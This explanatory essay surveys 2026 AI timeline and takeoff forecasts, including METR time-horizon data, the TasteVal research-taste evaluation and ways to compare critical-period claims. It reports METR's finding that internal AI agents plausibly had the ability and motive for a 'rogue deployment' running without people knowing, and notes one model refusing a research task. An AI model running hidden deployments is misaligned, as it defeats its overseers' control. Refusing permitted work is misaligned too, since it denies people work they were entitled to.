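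Some of the jobs that staff gave the AI may have been impossible, which could explain part of the gap. If more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect AI couldn't succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam's critics have raised this problem and also suggested that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, might be far ahead of the other two companies.

Even a 33-fold gap would be only about five doublings. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in about 18 months. Naam thinks they are growing much more slowly.

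### Whether AI can choose good experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste, or at least the part that consists of designing experiments and learning from them. It is the P-Zero Research evaluation whose early results had already influenced Lifland's forecasts.

TasteVal has eight tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test acts as the researcher. It decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but never writes the code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments on a single H100 chip. The researcher can use up to 40 hours of chip time over 120 hours.

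Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main score is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs ÷ chip time the AI needs

to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. That is roughly like getting as far in 17 hours as the best expert got in 40. It refused to do one task, so its score covers the other seven. Its runs cost about $280 each on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

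Since December 2025, the multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months. But the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved much more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final results are.

Using the same coding agent throughout keeps differences in coding skill out of the comparison, although a different agent could change the scores. The arrangement doesn't seem to have held models back, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it played both roles.

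The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Each task has a quick, clear score and needs only one chip, and the researcher doesn't have to choose the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure how large the drop is, but the drop matters because real research often lacks a clear score.

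Models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this may reflect the tasks more than any lack of originality in AI.

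Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on their small tasks.

### Forecasts for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier throughout 2026. In the first quarter, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

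*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again in August. It also relied less on time horizons than before, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have.

The November update focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, whereas in August even Kokotajlo's median was around the end of 2028. The Automated Coder comes first in their model, so it would probably also arrive by the end of 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028.

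METR's study of Anthropic influenced this change more than anything else, so the new dates depend heavily on evidence that the public can't see. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027 or mid-2028. But these aren't independent, since several use data from Anthropic. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

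### Which starting events have happened

| Starting event | Who uses it | Has it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | Ord | Yes |
| AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks | Davidson | Unclear |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | Probably not |
| AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research | Cotra | Probably not |
| AI is in wide use | People who study diffusion | Yes, but without a transformed economy |
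| Someone could destroy civilisation with AI | Some users of "acute risk period" | No good evidence that it has |

Davidson's 20 per cent is hard to test because it measures what AI is able to do, not how much it is used. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But AI could fall short of that standard and still be able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, much of which is more routine than Epoch's.

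Outsiders can't directly observe whether an AI company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so they can't be sure whether the Automated Coder has arrived. If OpenAI's AI is reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, the company presumably still needs its engineers.

METR (2026) gives the most direct answer for the automation of AI research as a whole. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR was uncertain but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Cotra's crunch time therefore probably hasn't started.

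People disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed a lower threshold, the one in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it has. Naam describes Anthropic as saying that it will soon reach a threshold where AI doubles its pace of progress. If only AI's own contribution counts, the estimate of 1.7 falls just short of a doubling, but it is uncertain enough that Cotra could easily be right.

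AI is already in wide use, and spending on it is growing quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he had data for. But the world economy is growing far more slowly than the 19 per cent a year in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

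The ability to cause a catastrophe is harder to judge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. That is a serious warning, but such a group would still be far from able to destroy civilisation. The acute risk period started decades ago under the broader definition, which includes nuclear war.

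The response window may also have opened. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, and governments to follow with an international agreement. They expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. They think governments need to act before the Automated Coder arrives. Leicht's window hasn't opened, because it starts only once human-level AI is widely used.

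## How to compare two claims

Two people who give different lengths for the critical period may still expect the same things to happen at the same times. A reader can check in five steps:

1. Write down each claim's starting event and ending event.
2. Put all the events on one line, in the order they will probably happen.
3. See whether the two periods coincide, overlap or are separate, or whether one lies inside the other.
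4. Convert the numbers to the same terms where possible, for example by adding the time between two different starting events.
5. Name the disagreement that is left.

### Placing four claims on one line

Davidson expected about three years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Gan assumed 18 months from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Cotra discussed gaps of 6, 12 or 18 months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. Christiano's definition depends on whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

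Gan's and Cotra's events fit on one line:

Automated Coder → automated AI research → TED-AI → superintelligence.

Davidson's starting and ending events are harder to place. His ending event should come at roughly the same time as TED-AI. It only requires AI to match ordinary professionals, which is easier than matching top experts, but it also requires enough chips to replace everyone. His starting event could come before or after the Automated Coder, because AI companies might automate most of their own work before AI can do a fifth of everyone else's.

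Two estimates are easiest to compare when they use the same start and end points. In Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, the median simulation took 2.9 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a web page about the same model, gives 3.6 years. Both figures measure the time from 20 to 100 per cent and assume that AGI arrives by 2100, so the difference presumably comes from the model's settings.

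Davidson also estimated a period for software and hardware research alone, about five years from 20 per cent automation to full automation. That period ends roughly where Cotra's begins, so someone could believe both estimates and expect five years of gradual automation, then a year to superintelligence. "Five years" and "12 months" would look like a serious disagreement if they were quoted without the events that start and end each period.

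Gan's and Cotra's periods overlap. Let *a* be the number of months from the Automated Coder to automated research, *b* the months from there to TED-AI, and *c* the months from TED-AI to superintelligence. Using Cotra's middle figure,

*a* + *b* = 18 and *b* + *c* = 12, so *a* − *c* = 6.

Both figures can be right if *a* is six months longer than *c*. Anyone who expects the rest of AI research to be automated within six months of coding has to reject one of them. With Cotra's 18 months, *a* and *c* would have to be equal for both figures to be right.

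If one period lies inside another, a reader can sometimes convert a probability from one to the other without knowing anything else. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 per cent chance in under three, according to the AI Futures Project. Cotra's period lies inside his and can't last longer, so Lifland should have given at least a 30 per cent chance that hers would last less than a year, and at least a 60 per cent chance that it would last less than three. Cotra didn't attach probabilities to her figures, so they don't show whether she expected a faster takeoff than he did.

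Christiano's definition is the hardest to compare with the others because it gives a yes-or-no answer and depends on economic output instead of AI ability. Applying it to Cotra's 12 months requires an estimate of how quickly more capable AI leads to more goods and services. Davidson also considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, as a rise from 5 per cent a year to 30 per cent, but chose to measure ability. His model still simulates the economy, so a reader could run it and look for the two doublings in Christiano's definition.

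| Pair | How the periods relate | Can a reader compare them? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Gan | Similar endings, but the order of the starts is unclear | Only with an estimate of the time between the starts |
| Davidson and Cotra | Probably overlap | Only in part, though his research-only period comes just before hers |
| Gan and Cotra | Overlap | Yes, with estimates for the stages they don't share |
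| Davidson and Christiano | Ability and output | Yes, by running Davidson's model of the economy |
| Gan and Christiano | Ability and output | Not without a model of the economy |
| Cotra and Christiano | Ability and output | Not without a model of the economy |

Cotra suggests another measure in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI automated all the thinking that their scientists and engineers do.

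On the classic fast-takeoff view, technology outside software changes little for some months while software improves enormously. Then centuries of progress arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips before progress can speed up that much, so people outside the AI companies would see changes earlier. The world would still become unrecognisable within years. Both sides could use progress outside software as a measure, because everyone could see new batteries and robots, unlike the abilities of an unreleased model.

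### A milder AGI makes takeoff longer

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match top experts in 2031 and to become superintelligent in 2033. One thinks GPT-5, released in 2025, was already AGI, so for that forecaster takeoff from AGI to superintelligence lasts eight years. The other starts counting in 2031 and gets two years, even though they disagree only about whether to call GPT-5 AGI.

Cotra thinks this is common. People who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to use a less demanding definition of it, so the takeoffs they predict sound longer than they would under a stricter one. A government that heard "eight years" might think it had plenty of time to wait and see, when it would have only two years after AI reached the level of top experts.

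A milder definition of superintelligence makes takeoff look shorter, while a milder definition of takeoff's starting point makes it look longer. If someone uses mild definitions of both, the two effects may partly cancel out, and the length will look ordinary even though it covers a much less dramatic change.

Asking each forecaster to give dates for the same specific milestones avoids the problem. In the example, the dates for top-expert AI and superintelligence would match, which would end the argument about speed. If the dates differed, the forecasters could at least argue about the milestones that mattered.

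### How far a threshold can move the answer

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model that can be used to calculate the effect of changing a definition. The model puts AI capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of a given research approach. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, numbers chosen for illustration.

Progress gets harder closer to the limit. If AI doesn't speed up its own development, the time in years to reach level *x* is

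*T*(*x*) = 24 × *x* ÷ (1 − *x*).

AGI then takes 24 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 24 years and superintelligence takes 24 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 96 years, so the period between them is 72 years. (The 24 puts AGI in 2050, roughly what surveys of experts suggest.) If we raise the bar for superintelligence from 0.8 to 0.9, it takes 24 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 216 years, and the period grows from 72 years to 192 even though nothing about the AI has changed.

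Burtsev then adds feedback, so that better AI speeds up research after a delay of six months. With the strongest feedback in the paper's main scenarios, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence about five months later. The table shows how the period between them changes when the thresholds move. Burtsev gives the lengths in the top row, and the others follow from the same equations.

| AGI threshold | Superintelligence threshold | Length without feedback | Length with strong feedback |
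|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 72 years | 5 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 80 years | 8 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 60 years | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 32 years | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 192 years | 7 months |

Without feedback, the definition of superintelligence matters far more than the definition of AGI, because progress at 0.9 is a hundred times slower than today and even a small extra distance takes decades. With strong feedback, lowering the bar for AGI adds slightly more time than raising the bar for superintelligence, because AI improves fairly slowly just before it reaches AGI and very quickly afterwards. So someone who expects an intelligence explosion should define the starting event especially carefully, and someone who expects slow progress should do the same for the ending event.

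Nobody knows where a real AI system would fall on Burtsev's scale, and the lengths aren't forecasts. The exercise helps separate a change in definition from a change in expectations. Going from 72 years to 192 only changes the definition, while going from 72 years to five months means that AI has started to contribute much more to its own development.

The model also shows why similar AGI dates don't imply similar takeoffs. With the weakest feedback Burtsev considers, AGI arrives less than three years earlier than with none, but the period from AGI to superintelligence is 19 years shorter. Feedback has more time to build up before superintelligence, so it changes the superintelligence date more.

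### Why medians don't add

The calculation with *a*, *b* and *c* works for a single scenario in which each stage takes a fixed time, but not for medians.

Suppose a transition has two independent stages. Each has a 60 per cent chance of taking 1 year and a 40 per cent chance of taking 10 years, so each has a median of 1 year. The possible totals are:

- 2 years, with a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent
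- 11 years, with a chance of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent
- 20 years, with a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent.

The median total is 11 years, although the medians of the two stages add up to 2. The transition has only about a one-in-three chance of being that short, because either stage can cause a long delay, and at least one of them is more likely than not to do so.

Averages do add, so two stages that each take 4.6 years on average take 9.2 years on average in total. But forecasters in this field usually publish medians, partly because even a small chance of a delay of many decades can greatly raise an average.

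The result also depends on whether the stages are independent. If one factor, such as the supply of chips, made both stages fast or both slow, the transition would have a 60 per cent chance of taking 2 years and a 40 per cent chance of taking 20. The median total would then be 2 years, so adding the medians would give the right answer.

Real forecasts are probably somewhere in between. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, using Lifland's settings, 17 per cent of simulations had a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. The share was 35 per cent among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Simulations with fast progress before that milestone therefore tended to have fast progress after it, partly because the group had built such links into its settings.

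Someone who wants a median length for the whole period should ask the forecaster for it directly, because subtracting median dates is as unreliable as adding the median lengths of the period's parts.

### Risk over different lengths

Two people can also agree about how dangerous AI is and still give very different risks, because one of them is thinking about a longer period. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a month, the chance over *n* months is

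1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which comes to about 6 per cent over 6 months, 11 per cent over 12, 17 per cent over 18 and 30 per cent over 36. Someone who expects a one-year critical period would say 11 per cent, and someone who expects three years would say 30.

Two people can also agree on the total risk but disagree about the risk per month. If both put the risk over the whole period at 30 per cent, the person who expects it to last one year must think AI is about three times as dangerous in any given month as the person who expects three years. They might want very different government policies. Ending the period sooner would help if the danger came steadily with time, while the person who thinks each month is more dangerous might see more value in emergency controls.

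The calculation assumes that the danger depends on time. Gan's distinction between two kinds of hazard implies that it might instead come from each improvement in AI. If a series of improvements carries a total risk of 11 per cent, spreading them over 36 months instead of 12 would leave the total unchanged but lower the monthly risk to about 0.3 per cent. The total could fall too if researchers used the extra time well. Before converting a risk from one length of transition to another, a reader therefore has to know whether its author means the risk per month or the risk of the whole transition.

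### Forecasts, plans and dates

A full-speed forecast of the critical period's length, like those the AI Futures Project now makes, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A forecast that includes policy has to account for the chance that governments step in.

The two can have the same median. Suppose takeoff would take two years at full speed and ten years under an international agreement, and the chance of an agreement is 15 per cent. This is within the range of 5 to 20 per cent that Rodriguez and Cox report for Plan A or something like it. The median is still two years, since full speed remains much more likely. Only the average changes, from 2 years to

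0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.2 years.

The median would jump to ten years only if an agreement became more likely than not. So a reader can't tell from a median alone whether the forecaster has considered policy.

*AI 2040* is a plan rather than a forecast, so its date doesn't contradict a forecast of superintelligence in 2030. The later date depends on an agreement to slow down. Arguments that the plan wouldn't work, or that it isn't worth the wait, are about policy and not about how quickly AI can improve.

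Dates cause similar confusion, because two people might agree on when AI research will be automated and still disagree about whether the takeoff that follows would last months or decades. For example, a model that METR published in February 2026 treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it can estimate the date of automation but not the length of takeoff.

Some warnings that mention a number of years are really about a date. Suppose that in November 2026 someone warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. That period would run from the warning to November 2029, whatever AI could do by then. If the same person repeated the warning a year later, the period would run from November 2027 to November 2030.

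To compare this with Cotra's 12 months, a reader needs a date for the automation of AI research. All of Cotra's period would fall within the three years if automation happened at the end of 2027, but none of it would if automation happened in 2030. The warning is also about the chance of a takeover, so someone could agree with the speaker about how fast AI will improve and still think the risk is low because they expect alignment to work.

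A three-year warning may also seem to conflict with a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. For world output to double over the four years to November 2029, after growing by about 3 per cent in the first of them, it would have to grow by

(2 ÷ 1.03)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 25 per cent

in each of the other three. That is very unlikely, so a takeover by November 2029 would almost certainly come before a four-year doubling was complete. But Christiano's definition only concerns the order of the two doublings, and a takeover could happen before either, so the warning wouldn't contradict it.

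The warning would be harder to reconcile with a belief that weaker AI will transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrive. But a person can think one course of events is most likely and still think another carries a high risk.

### Similar goals from different baselines

People sometimes say how long they want the critical period to last without saying how long they expect it to last. In Cotra's example from the 80,000 Hours interview, people who fear catastrophe expect it to last one year and might want to stretch it to ten, while accelerationists expect 50 or 100 years and want to cut that to 35. The lengths they expect differ by a factor of 50 to 100, but the lengths they want differ by a factor of only 3.5. The first group wants AI to progress at a tenth of the speed they expect, and accelerationists want it to progress 1.4 to 2.9 times as fast as they expect.

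People who fear catastrophe are also timing something slightly different from accelerationists. They mean the time until AI overturns society, while accelerationists mean the time until people have spread and captured its benefits. Even if everyone agreed on "20 years", they would still need to say what should have happened by then.

Asking people what they would want if the other side's baseline were right helps separate their expectations from their preferences. An accelerationist who became convinced that AI would overturn society within a year might well want to slow it down. Someone who fears catastrophe might be happy to cut red tape if AI needed a century to spread. If so, their disagreement is mostly about what will happen by default. If the accelerationist still wanted to go faster, the two would also disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

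People disagree widely about the default. Wiblin pointed out that some thoughtful people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, while others expect the economy to grow by 1,000 per cent a year or more at its peak. Cotra thinks each side relies on a different part of history. People who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when leading economies grew by about 2 per cent a year while electricity, television and computers arrived. People who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, when growth sped up from perhaps 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC.

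Both sides also have an explanation for why the other is wrong, which makes it harder for either to change its mind. People who expect slow change think that enthusiasts always predict a revolution and forget the obstacles. People who expect fast change think that sceptics always assume obstacles, but that the ones they name might keep growth below 1,000 per cent without holding it at 2 per cent.

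Sarma and colleagues found that people who use the same definitions and have the same information still disagree substantially about AGI, so better definitions won't settle these disputes. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation can reach very different conclusions.

Cotra thinks the most flexible way to make progress may be for people to make near-term predictions, explain how these follow from their longer-term views, and then check who was right. She helped fund a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asks AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters for such predictions, including how well AI will do on particular benchmarks and whether companies will report that AI has slowed their hiring. Some of the questions resolve within six months. If the critical period lasts longer than that, people who disagree about the next 50 years could start to learn something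 before it ends.
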